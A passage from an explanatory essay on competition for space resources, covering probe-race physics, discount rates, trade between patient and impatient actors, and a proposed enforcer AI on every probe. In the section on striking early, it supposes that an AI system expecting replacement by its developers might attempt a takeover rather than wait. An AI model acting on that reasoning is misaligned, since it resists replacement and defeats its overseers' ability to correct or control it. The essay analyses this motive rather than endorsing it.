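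According to Anderson and Hill, this was because club members kept whatever they saved, while legislators didn't. They describe a similar problem in the North Sea, where Britain awarded oil licences to companies based partly on how much drilling they promised. A space treaty that recognised only claims with working settlements could cause the same kind of waste. Rivals that wrote the rules for themselves would have a reason to accept cheaper evidence, such as a registered map.

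### Cutting safety to save time

Racers may save time by testing less, and these models leave out the added risk of failure. Suppose a probe launched today has an 80% chance of doing what its makers want, and another century of work would raise that to 99%. With no rivals, an actor that doesn't discount the future should wait, but one that discounts at more than about 0.2% a year should launch now, because it would lose more from the delay than it would gain from the extra reliability.

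Patience therefore favours caution until a rival appears. If a rival is about to launch, the patient actor should wait only if it expects to get at least 81% of the territory it would win by leaving now. That is unlikely if both start from the same solar system with equally fast probes, because the one that leaves a century earlier reaches every destination a century earlier. The patient actor then has as much reason to take the 20% risk as the impatient one.

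A long journey leaves some room to wait if probes are still improving. On a trip of 2.5 million years, a probe that is 0.004% faster makes up for a century's delay. Nearby stars leave much less room, because on a 42-year trip a probe with a century's head start arrives before the later one launches.

The untested part of a probe may be its goals rather than its engine. Building a fast probe could take less time than working out what its descendants should do with a galaxy, and the makers may have no way to correct those goals later. An actor that expects most hastily chosen goals to be nearly worthless should be willing to give up a lot of territory to choose better ones. If hasty goals have a 1% chance of being good and careful ones have a 90% chance, the actor does better by waiting even if it keeps only 2% of the territory.

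## Can a racer claim more by spending more?

In Wei Dai's contest model, a racer wins more territory by spending more resources. If that is wrong, even patient rivals may have nothing to gain by using up their resources. The answer depends largely on how many resources it takes to go faster.

Slow probes need little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a 10-kilogram probe needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach 1% of light speed, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Reaching 10% of light speed takes 100 times as much. But slow probes lose races to fast ones, and the energy needed rises steeply near light speed.

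In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg calculates what rivals could do if they could turn any matter entirely into energy. This is a generous assumption, since fusing hydrogen converts less than 1% of its mass. He also assumes that nobody would invade a settled system for its resources, because the owners could burn them first.

### More probes or faster probes

Suppose an actor turns a share *f* of its mass into probes and the rest into energy to accelerate them. A probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*². Here γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), and has nothing to do with discounting. It equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as the probe nears light speed. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives γ = 1/*f*, so the speed is:

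*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

The table shows how far behind a light signal the probes would arrive.

| Share of mass turned into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Lag over 100 light years | Lag to Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 129 years | 3.2 million years |
| 50% | 87% | 15 years | 390,000 years |
| 10% | 99.5% | 6 months | 12,600 years |
| 1% | 99.995% | 2 days | 125 years |

Going from the third row to the fourth means sending a tenth as many probes of the same size. The probes would then reach a target 100 light years away six months sooner.

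Sandberg also asks how to reach everything within a large sphere as soon as possible. The probes should all arrive at the same time, because any energy used to get a nearby probe to its target early would be better used to speed up a distant one. If we ignore the expansion of space, the fastest plan turns about 27% of the available mass into probes. On that basis, one solar system's mass could send at least five million kilograms of probes to each of the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

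### Braking, dust and radiation

A probe that must stop at its destination has to carry fuel for braking. With a perfect engine that turns matter into light, the probe must weigh 3.7 times its payload at launch if it travels at 87% of light speed, and 20 times its payload if it travels at 99.5%. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket braking from 87% would need to weigh about 64,000 times its payload, and a fission rocket 200 trillion times. Racers without near-perfect engines would need another way to slow down, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars.

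Heavier probes can travel faster through dust because they can survive larger impacts. If a probe is as tightly bound as diamond and must survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain, its speed limit is about 63% of light speed if it weighs one kilogram and 97% if it weighs ten. Typical grains are millions of times lighter, but astronomers don't know how common the large ones are.

An actor can also send spare probes. The chance of avoiding a fatal collision falls exponentially with distance, so the number of probes needed rises exponentially. If each probe has a 37% chance of surviving a given distance, an actor must send about three to expect one to arrive. Over ten times that distance, it must send about 22,000. Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for spares are either minor or overwhelming, with little in between.

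Gas is also a problem, because it hits a fast probe as a beam of radiation. At 87% of light speed, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight near Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A thin rod one metre long, with a front of one square centimetre, could reach 99.995% before getting that hot.

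These limits still allow very fast travel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, had already considered probes travelling between galaxies at up to 99% of light speed. But the limits prevent a racer from gaining speed indefinitely by spending more.

### When the richer side wins

Suppose one side has twice the resources of the other, and both send equally heavy probes to the same stars. If the poorer side's probes reach 87% of light speed, the richer side's reach 97% and arrive 12 years earlier at a star 100 light years away. The richer side wins every star. In Wei Dai's model, by contrast, a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins only two thirds of the territory.

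The poorer side could target only a quarter of the stars, which would let its probes travel at 99% of light speed and arrive first. But if the richer side sees this plan, it can shift resources to the same stars and still win them, though it would reach some of the others later. Sandberg concludes that the side with more resources wins if each can see what the other is doing. Otherwise, the poorer side may win some targets by surprise.

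The outcome depends on how much each side is willing to spend, which depends on patience as well as wealth. A patient actor with 20% of the solar system could win Andromeda with fairly slow ships if the owner of the other 80% discounted the future at even 1% a year. As with land claims, a side that can see it will lose has little reason to compete, so an open race between unequal rivals might waste very little.

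Once both sides reach the speed limit, neither can arrive earlier by spending more on fuel, but each can send more probes and hope that the other side's probes fail. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets and suggests that this could lead rivals to launch probes that will probably fail, with the richer side taking the safe targets and leaving the risky ones to the poorer side.

### How long to wait for a faster ship

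Suppose a ship can leave now at speed *v*₁, or a better one can leave after a delay of *d* years at speed *v*₂. Over a distance *L*, the later ship arrives first if:

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

A ship travelling a billion light years at near light speed arrives about a year sooner if it goes faster by one part in a billion, so that improvement is worth waiting up to a year for. The next table gives the longest worthwhile wait for some larger improvements.

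| Improvement, as a share of light speed | Proxima Centauri | Andromeda | A billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 21 years | 12.5 million years | 5 billion years |
| 90% to 99% | 5 months | 250,000 years | 100 million years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2 weeks | 23,000 years | 9 million years |

The rule depends only on arrival dates, so it applies to both patient and impatient actors. But an impatient actor has nearby targets, so it may launch first if both have the same technology.

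Two rivals heading for the same distant galaxy should both wait if they expect much better ships. Sandberg suggests they might wait until their technology stops improving, and the richer side would then win. That gives the poorer side a reason to launch early and in secret. A big enough head start could be permanent, because the expansion of space would eventually carry the leader's settlements out of its rival's reach.

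### Taking nearby stars to reach distant ones

A racer can also collect fuel while it waits. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The first has 80% of the solar system's resources, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives in 240 years. The second has the other 20%, can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years.

But suppose the second group starts by settling nearby space, where each cubic light year holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of matter. It then puts everything it has gathered into one fast trip and arrives 214 years after the start of the race. The plan works because the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. After 12 years it would hold nearly five solar systems' worth of matter, enough to send its probes at more than 98% of light speed. It must gather for at least seven years to collect enough fuel to win, but after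 more than 40 years the first group is too far ahead.

The example leaves out the time needed to turn captured matter into launch energy. Sandberg notes that he and Armstrong had estimated this at about 40 years. With that delay, the second group would arrive in year 254 and lose the race. Over a distance of two million light years the plan is much safer, because the higher speed saves more than 300,000 years. The first group could also have avoided defeat by using its faster probes to take the nearby stars itself. Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

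This weakens the simple claim about who competes for nearby resources. A patient actor that wants distant galaxies may do best to take the neighbouring stars first. A mildly impatient rival wants those stars for their own sake, so the two could compete for them.

However, the patient actor needs a limited amount of nearby matter. The radius of the region it must harvest grows only with the cube root of γ − 1, so raising γ from 2 to 100 million multiplies that radius by 464. At that speed, even the faint background radiation of space becomes a serious obstacle. If a launch at γ = 2 used up one solar system, the faster one would use up 100 million, or about 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way.

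Refuelling along the way also extends a probe's reach, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe that accelerates once to half of light speed can get about 4 billion light years from home. Stopping every billion years to refuel extends this by 86%, to 7.5 billion, which brings more than six times the volume within reach. At 80% of light speed, refuelling adds 60% to the distance, and it adds even less at higher speeds.

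Alien civilisations could also affect where a patient actor should aim. If they appear at random, Sandberg finds that the best targets lie at roughly the typical distance between them. There is much less to claim closer in, and aliens have probably already taken what lies further out. An actor with no rivals on Earth might therefore still have a reason to hurry, but it would act on that reason only if it cared about events hundreds of millions of years in the future.

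### How much would a race burn?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that competing settlers would use up more and more resources to claim others sooner, which he called burning the cosmic commons. Sandberg's results suggest otherwise, because the resources settlers need for speed are tiny compared with those in the space they can reach. He doubts that settlement would waste much, except where racers send huge numbers of spares or lottery tickets. But he warns that settlers who have moved far apart can't enforce rules on each other, so bad rules at the start could lead to major waste later.

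The disagreement came up again in 2026 in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a discussion that Wei Dai started on LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that a very small share of an actor's resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help, though he said he hadn't looked into it seriously. Wei Dai replied with a language model's argument that the energy needed to outrun a rival grows without limit, so racers would have to burn almost everything around them. When another participant objected that this argument lacked numbers, Wei Dai agreed that it wasn't conclusive.

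The missing figures for energy and travel time mostly support Greenblatt on speed. Going from 99% of light speed to 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets a probe to Proxima two weeks earlier. Each additional nine takes roughly three times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. But if the first to arrive takes everything, a lead of one minute is as good as a lead of a century. Evenly matched rivals could therefore keep using more energy to arrive slightly sooner, until dust or heat prevented them from going faster or random delays mattered more than the time saved.

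Wei Dai then proposed other ways to turn resources into territory. Racers could send more colony ships, or warships to fight for each system. They might also have to stop and build new probes on the way to the most distant galaxies. If they could convert stars into energy quickly, each new colony would have a reason to burn its own star to win the next targets.

Sandberg's delay rule helps show when colonies like these would matter. Suppose a colony needs 40 years to turn its star into launch energy, while probes from home fly past at 99% of light speed. New probes from the colony at 99.9% would overtake them only after about 4,400 light years. If the probes from home are already at the speed limit, the colony's probes can never catch up. Wei Dai's argument about colonies is therefore strongest for targets that probes from home can't reach at all. Dust could put some targets out of their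 reach, since the number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with distance.

Greenblatt also thought that rivals could fairly easily negotiate an end to such waste. Wei Dai replied that an actor that could credibly threaten to burn everything would still get better terms than a cautious or altruistic one, even if nobody carried out the threat.

*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an even more wasteful race. In its scenario, probes collect matter and multiply in flight, so a fleet can settle a whole galaxy at once instead of landing in one place and spreading out from there. Competition pushes the fleets to go ever faster, and they burn a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it, as rocket fuel. Accelerating one kilogram of collected matter to 99% of light speed takes at least the mass-energy of another six kilograms, so at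 least six sevenths of what the probes pick up would go into moving the rest.

The main objection to this scenario is that picking up matter could slow a fleet down more than it helps. A commenter argued that a probe flying straight at 99% of light speed would beat one that flew at 99.9% but made detours for fuel. The post's author replied that probes could stop rarely enough to average more than 90% of light speed, in which case they would compete to make as few stops as possible. The probes themselves would then leave most of the matter along the route untouched.

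A later comment in the 2026 discussion appears to be by Toby Ord, since another participant calls its writer Toby. He used to think Hanson was probably right, but after spending some time on the question he put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%. He noted that Hanson never estimated the loss, and that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, settlers might use only the starlight available during the race. If a race across the Milky Way lasted 100,000 years, that would be about 0.001% of the light a Sun-like star gives off in its lifetime, and a far smaller share of its mass.

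Ord also doubted that racers could quickly use up the energy a star would otherwise release over billions of years. But he agreed with Wei Dai that sending more and more ships to fight over each system could be very wasteful, and he didn't think there were strong arguments either way.

### The missing calculation

To answer this question, someone would have to estimate how much of the matter settlers reach would be burned in competing for it. The first launch would add little to the total, because even if rivals burned the entire solar system to send their first probes across the reachable universe, they would lose only one star system out of about 10^22. The loss would be large only if settlers in most systems also burned much of the matter there.

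Whether they would do so depends on several unknown quantities:

- the top speed of a probe of a given mass, which depends on how common large dust grains are
- the furthest distance a probe can travel without stopping to build more
- the time a colony needs to turn a star into launch energy
- the number of attacking ships needed to overcome a settlement's defences, or to win a system that two sides reach together

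With estimates of these, one could replace the spending rule in Wei Dai's model with one based on physics and repeat the calculation for each generation of colonies. Even an actor that didn't discount the future would stop adding probes at the speed limit if one more added nothing to its chance of winning. But if each extra warship improved the odds, the most patient actors would burn the most resources.

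## Would impatient actors fight over nearby resources or trade with patient ones?

An impatient actor cares mostly about what it will own in the next few decades. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the first 50 years of owning something account for 91% of the value of owning it forever. At 20%, the first ten years account for 84%. Unless the actor's probes are very fast, the stars add little to the value of what it can own. If the probes travel at a tenth of light speed after a 50-year build-up, the stars are worth only 0.07 Suns to an actor that discounts at 5%. It would mainly want energy, computing power, territory and political power on Earth, and then the sunlight, planets and asteroids of the solar system.

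Companies already compete for the space around Earth. When the rocket company SpaceX went public in June 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) calls the plans far-fetched and notes that no global system manages traffic in orbit.

But actors can compete for resources without fighting over them. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and almost all of it goes unused. For a long time, impatient actors might gain more by collecting this sunlight than by seizing each other's power stations.

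### When fighting pays

An attack is a kind of investment, because the attacker bears the losses in weapons, damage and trade now and collects the gains later. Suppose an attack costs 500 and has a 50% chance of capturing factories that produce 100 a year, starting a year from now. That chance is worth 1,000 to an actor that discounts at 5% a year, but only 250 to one that discounts at 20%. The attack is worthwhile only at discount rates below 10%, so patience makes this war more likely, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model.

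Impatience favours fighting when the attacker can win quickly and immediately use what it seizes. A ruler who can seize a full treasury this week benefits even if they place no value on next year. Delayed punishment also deters impatient actors less than patient ones, though rivals in the same solar system can usually respond quickly.

Even when an actor would gain by attacking, it may gain more from a deal. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements competing to control the first AI powerful enough to take over the future. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other to end the suffering of wild animals. If each has a 50% chance of winning everything, each has an expected value of 50 out of a possible 100. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, each side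 might get 60 for certain.

Tomasik credits Fearon with the general point that two fully informed states should prefer a settlement based on each side's chance of winning. McBride and Skaperdas's rivals were an exception because they couldn't trust each other to disarm. Rivals may also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win, or because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Some actors might prefer to gamble, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. If doubling an actor's resources makes them four times as valuable to it, a 50% chance of everything is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half.

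### Why an impatient actor might strike early

Deals are harder to reach when one side is pulling ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be nine times the size of China's, and America could easily crush its rival. A state that expects to fall this far behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a superintelligent AI to keep the peace on Earth, warns that states falling behind might even start a nuclear war to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive advantage.

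Whether an impatient actor would strike depends on how soon the danger would come. The table shows what share of the present value of its holdings an actor would lose if a rival took everything after a given delay.

| Time until the rival takes over | Loss at a 5% discount rate | Loss at a 20% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 83% |
| 10 years | 61% | 16% |
| 30 years | 23% | 0.4% |

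Of two actors, only the more patient would worry much about a takeover 30 years away, but both would worry about one next year. So if AI lets a rival pull ahead in months instead of decades, even very impatient actors gain a motive to strike first.

An AI system that expects its developers to replace it next month has an especially strong motive to act soon. If it cares only about what it can do itself, it gains nothing by waiting, so it might attempt a takeover that would probably fail. A system with the same goals but less risk of being replaced could wait for better odds of success or a better offer.

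### Earth, the solar system or the stars?

Patient actors would also fight over nearby resources if whoever controlled them could decide who gets the rest. Jordan Stone, who studies how AI and space affect the long-term future, divides the competition into three stages. An actor might first win control of the future on Earth, through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone might win it in the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a huge fleet of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Otherwise, the competition moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70% of the outcome depends on Earth, about 30% on the solar system and almost none on the stars.

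The solar system matters in Stone's account because a Dyson swarm's collectors could power the mines and factories that make more collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 plan, 99% of the mining happens in the last four years of a 31-year project. Stone estimates that after four years of such growth, the first builder's collectors would cover 80 times their original area. If the first builder had started with $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up.

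Sharing the Sun might also be difficult, because anyone who builds closer to it can shade the collectors further out. And the owner of a swarm of collectors could control who leaves the solar system. If a rival used lasers to push a probe to another star, the owner could block the beam. If the probe also needed lasers to slow down, the owner could wait and block those, so that the probe flew past its target. Stone concludes that an actor who wants the galaxy should take the Sun first.

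One commenter objected to this argument that economic growth might give someone a decisive advantage before anyone needed to go to space. Earth leaves a lot of room for growth, since humanity could use more than 10,000 times as much energy before matching the sunlight that reaches the planet. Another argued that every faction able to build self-copying factories would already be expanding as fast as it could, so none would give its rivals a year's head start.

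Commenters also disagreed about speed and secrecy. Stone expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but one commenter calculated that machines that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone thought a builder had about a 20% chance of passing for an ordinary asteroid miner, and then only for a while. A sceptic said today's space industry is as far from the machines this would need as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery factory. Developing those machines quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, and that would be hard to hide.

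In his replies, Stone agreed that the danger he describes is much like that of one country outgrowing the others on Earth. He still thought space might offer extra advantages to whoever moves first, such as the ability to shut others out.

Stone's percentages are guesses, but if he is roughly right, patient actors have the most to gain from controlling the solar system. With the slower probes described earlier, the Sun and the stars together are worth 62 Suns to an actor that discounts at 1% and 1.07 Suns to one that discounts at 5%. If controlling the Sun also brings control of the stars, the patient actor should be willing to risk far more for it. The fiercest fights over nearby resources might then be between patient actors.

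### Why the two sides could trade

If neither side can dominate the other, they could divide space according to what each values most. Suppose 1 unit of resources is nearby and 100 units are far away. The patient side values every unit at 1. The impatient side values the nearby unit at 1 and each distant unit at 0.001, as an actor with a 5% discount rate would if the distant units took 140 years to reach.

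If they split everything equally, the impatient side gets 0.5 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.55, and the patient side gets 50.5. If the impatient side instead takes the nearby unit and the patient side takes everything else, the impatient side gets 1 and the patient side gets 100. Both nearly double their payoffs with the same total resources.

The impatient side could demand distant units as well, but it would gain little. Taking 49.5 of them would leave the patient side no better off than an equal split and would raise the impatient side's total only from 1 to about 1.05. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, also gives the impatient side only the nearby unit.

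The gains shrink as the two sides become more alike. The next table keeps the 140-year delay and varies the impatient side's discount rate.

| Impatient side's discount rate | Its value for a distant unit | Its value from an equal split | Distant units it needs, besides the nearby one, to do as well | Most the patient side can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.55 | None | 100.45 |
| 3.3% | 0.01 | 1 | None | 100 |
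| 1.7% | 0.1 | 5.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 25.5 | 49 | 51 |
| 0% | 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

In the top row, the impatient side could give up 0.45 of the nearby unit and still match an equal split. At 1.7%, there is much less to gain. But for resources 2.5 million years away, a discount rate of about 0.0003% reduces the value of a distant unit to 0.001, so almost anyone who discounts at all could gain by selling a claim to another galaxy.

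Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists different rates of pure time preference as one of several reasons groups might trade in a technologically advanced society. Groups could also trade because they want different kinds of resources, care about different places or have different attitudes to risk. In one example, people with conventional moral views get the Milky Way, while people who want as much total wellbeing as possible get every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. The paper adds that superintelligent AI could make contracts much more reliable and bargaining take very little effort.

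The two sides could also divide resources by date. To an owner who discounts the future at 5% a year, the Sun's output after the first century accounts for less than 1% of its total value. Such an owner might keep the first century of output and sell the rights to the rest for a small payment now. The buyer would get nearly all of the Sun's remaining billions of years.

A stratified utopia is a more detailed version of dividing space by distance. Ordinary human values would shape Earth and the region around it, and more unusual values would shape larger and larger shells further out. Earth might look much like today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out there could be virtual worlds, then minds unlike ours, and finally matter arranged to produce as much value as possible according to some theory. The writer who proposed this in 2025 preferred dividing space to dividing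 time, because if the values were divided by date, the unusual ones would eventually take over Earth too.

He gave the arrangement about a 5% chance, which he got by multiplying four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that ordinary and unusual values both have substantial power, 45% that ordinary values stay focused on nearby resources, and 30% that the arrangement lasts.

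Critics pointed out that some people want incompatible things from the same place. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering that someone should end, while another may see a world managed by AI as a kind of torture. Both care about Earth, so giving one of them a distant galaxy may not resolve their conflict. Another commenter objected that unusual tastes and patience don't always go together. Someone might want a mechanical body and a home near the historical Earth, while someone with conventional tastes might want to fill distant galaxies with ordinary happy people.

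### Where trade breaks down

Trading with impatient actors doesn't settle disputes among patient ones. Suppose a second patient actor joins the earlier example, and all three start with equal shares. The patient actors can give the impatient one the whole nearby unit and keep 50 distant units each, which is better for all three than equal shares. But each patient actor would still like to have the other's 50 units.

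*Convergence and Compromise* argues that trade would help least if most actors have linear values and don't discount the future. Actors with similar values may find it harder to compromise. If Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, neither gains from the other's share. Each could gain by trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Some patient actors could use the same resources to meet both their goals, for example by creating beings that are both very happy and very wise, but the paper describes such overlaps as unlikely between actors with very specific linear goals.

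A patient actor may also need nearby resources to reach distant ones. If it needs 5% of them, the impatient actor still gets 95% and both gain. If it needs half, they can do no better than an equal split. Sandberg's estimate that one solar system's mass could send probes to every reachable star suggests that a patient actor could manage with much less than half. A patient actor with no patient rivals could also let the impatient actor use the Sun for a century first.

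Greater wealth could make impatient actors less willing to sell. As people get richer, they satisfy the wants that need few resources and spend more on those that can absorb any amount. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of someone who collects galaxies like stamps. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn, so people may keep finding private uses for extra resources. But wanting more resources doesn't by itself prevent the trade. An actor that values distant galaxies at 0.001 each will still sell them for little, unless it also becomes more patient. A patient buyer therefore has a reason to make a deal before the seller's patience grows.

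Threats are another danger. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. If Alice carries out such threats even occasionally, the harm could cancel much of the benefit of trade. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that banned threats would be stable.

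Differences in patience make trade attractive because each side places little value on what the other wants most. For the same reason, each side would lose little by carrying out a threat to destroy it. In the earlier example, if the impatient side wrecked every distant unit, it would lose at most 0.1 by its own values, while the patient side would lose almost everything. The patient side could threaten in return to ruin the nearby unit, losing about 1% of what it values.

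Distance makes promises hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his computers to produce happiness, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From Earth, Earl may not be able to tell which programs Andy's computers are running. Even if he could, the news would take two million years to reach him, and he would have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

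Tomasik considers sending digital representatives to a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains ours. Each session would take 110 million years, including travel both ways. The congress could send inspectors, but distant galaxies might destroy them without the congress ever finding out. He suggests instead that each galaxy could have a mix of factions strong enough to keep each other in check.

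These problems affect trades between patient actors most. An impatient actor would want its payment on Earth immediately, and promises due in two million years would be worthless to it. In return, it only has to let the patient side's probes leave, and the patient side can check that locally too.

A deeper objection is that nobody may respect the claims. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence and let people exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies. If the paper is right, impatient actors would have nothing to sell to patient ones.

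### Agreeing on shares before anyone leaves

Tomasik argues that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave, while all the factions can still meet and watch each other. They could each take a region, or they could agree on one compromise and build it into every probe. The compromise would remove the incentive to grab extra territory, since every probe would serve the same mixture of goals. But this would work only if the probes kept those goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very difficult to ensure.

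An early deal may also be unfair. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a hypothetical treaty in 1700 in which England gave up its claims in Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. We would reject that treaty today, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. Under the paper's proposal, a peacekeeping AI would block similar claims now. The same objection applies to trades between patient and impatient actors in which one side gives up galaxies for very little.

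It is also unclear what would happen if the talks failed. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal pointed out that on Earth, an AI could ban war and leave everyone with what they already own, but unclaimed resources have no such obvious default. The choice of default would matter far more to patient actors than to impatient ones. In the earlier example, a default that kept everyone at home would leave each side with 0.5. Compared with an equal split of everything, the impatient side would lose 0.05 and the patient side would lose 50.

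In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Its plan, *AI 2040*, has a supplement on governing space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the plan would give claims to space resources to a broad range of people, who could later sell them. The supplement's ideas include a waiting period before anyone can sell and a staged handout of the resources, with a tenth given out immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. If everyone alive today got an equal share of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would own about two and a half.

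The critique objects that rich buyers would end up with most of the galaxies. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It also warns that if wealth today will determine who owns galaxies forever, people have a reason to grab what they can now and to resist safety measures that slow them down. The supplement acknowledges a similar risk, that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will compete for power instead of cooperating.

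One of the critique's solutions is to ban the sale of galaxies, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A ban would protect people from bad deals but also prevent good ones. In the earlier example, both sides would have to keep the equal split, at 0.55 and 50.5. Handing out resources in stages would make mistakes easier to correct, though a commenter warned that people might copy themselves to claim more in later rounds.

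Delaying the launches would give everyone more time to agree, and waiting puts very few galaxies out of reach. A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, and checking what goes wrong at each step before anyone leaves. An impatient actor might accept such a delay for a small payment, because it hardly values anything beyond the solar system. A patient actor that expected to win a race would have the most reason to cheat, and one secret launch could be enough.

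### An enforcer on every probe

The most ambitious proposal, which Forethought made in August 2026, is for every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. Settlers would have to respect property rights, and they could not create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the universe. The idea develops a passing remark in the *AI 2040* supplement. The proposal's name, "nightwatchman", comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights.

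The enforcer would have to be local because distant governments would respond too slowly. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. In three months, light covers only about 6% of the distance to the nearest star.

In each new settlement, the nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else. It would watch large industrial projects and the creation of other superintelligent AIs. It would also stop probes from leaving if they didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman or if their launch broke rules against wasteful racing. If Earl and Andy chose, it could check that each kept his promise, which would make their trade possible. It might collect taxes for shared projects. It would accept changes to the rules from a legitimate authority as long as messages could reach it.

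Nightwatchmen would need to be in place before the first probe able to win a race or cause a disaster left the solar system. Forethought warns that settlers who left earlier might outrun or overpower any enforcer sent after them. This requirement could mean delaying the first launches until people had thought carefully about the rules and understood the dangers, though slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, could safely leave without a nightwatchman.

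Forethought accepts that the plan has serious drawbacks. One is lock-in, meaning early choices could become permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but dangerous actors could get around or rewrite rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. No government in history has been able to fix its laws forever, and Forethought is glad of that.

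A single flaw could also affect every settlement at once. If all the nightwatchmen share a design with a 1% chance of a serious fault, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail. With 100 independent designs, each with the same chance of a fault, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. Independent designs would be better if a failure harmed only the settlements using the faulty design, but worse if one rogue settlement could destroy everything.

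The third cost is surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large factory in its star system, which some people would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would not trust any present government with that power, because a government could also use tools for catching terrorists to find political opponents. It hopes developers will be able to prove that an AI enforces only the agreed rules, and says it would probably oppose the plan otherwise. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. But nothing would then prevent settlers from creating enormous suffering in their own galaxy.

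## Does competition favour patient actors?

An actor's patience affects whether it races, fights or trades, but competition can also change which actors remain. If patient actors keep gaining wealth or territory from impatient ones, they could end up with most of space even if they were rare at first.

### How patient savers end up with the wealth

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. In his model, a family saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and spends its savings when the interest rate is below it. Suppose three families discount at 1%, 3% and 5%, and the interest rate starts at 4%. The first two save, which adds to the supply of capital and pushes the interest rate down. Once it falls below 3%, the second family starts spending its savings too. The most patient family keeps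 saving until the interest rate reaches 1%.

Impatient families in this model borrow until they can barely stay alive after paying the interest. Ramsey concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the most satisfaction anyone could get, which he assumed a finite income could buy. A family that reaches bliss has no reason to save more, so several patient families can reach it.

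Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture in which households always want more. They can't borrow against their future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Patience therefore concentrates wealth most when patient actors always want more. If a limited amount would satisfy them, they may stop saving long before they own everything.

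How fast this happens depends on how much each saver spends. A saver has logarithmic utility if doubling its spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each year, such a saver spends a share of its wealth equal to its discount rate, whatever the interest rate is. Its wealth therefore grows at the interest rate minus its discount rate. If one saver discounts at 0.1% and another at 3%, and they start with equal wealth, the ratio between them after *t* years is:

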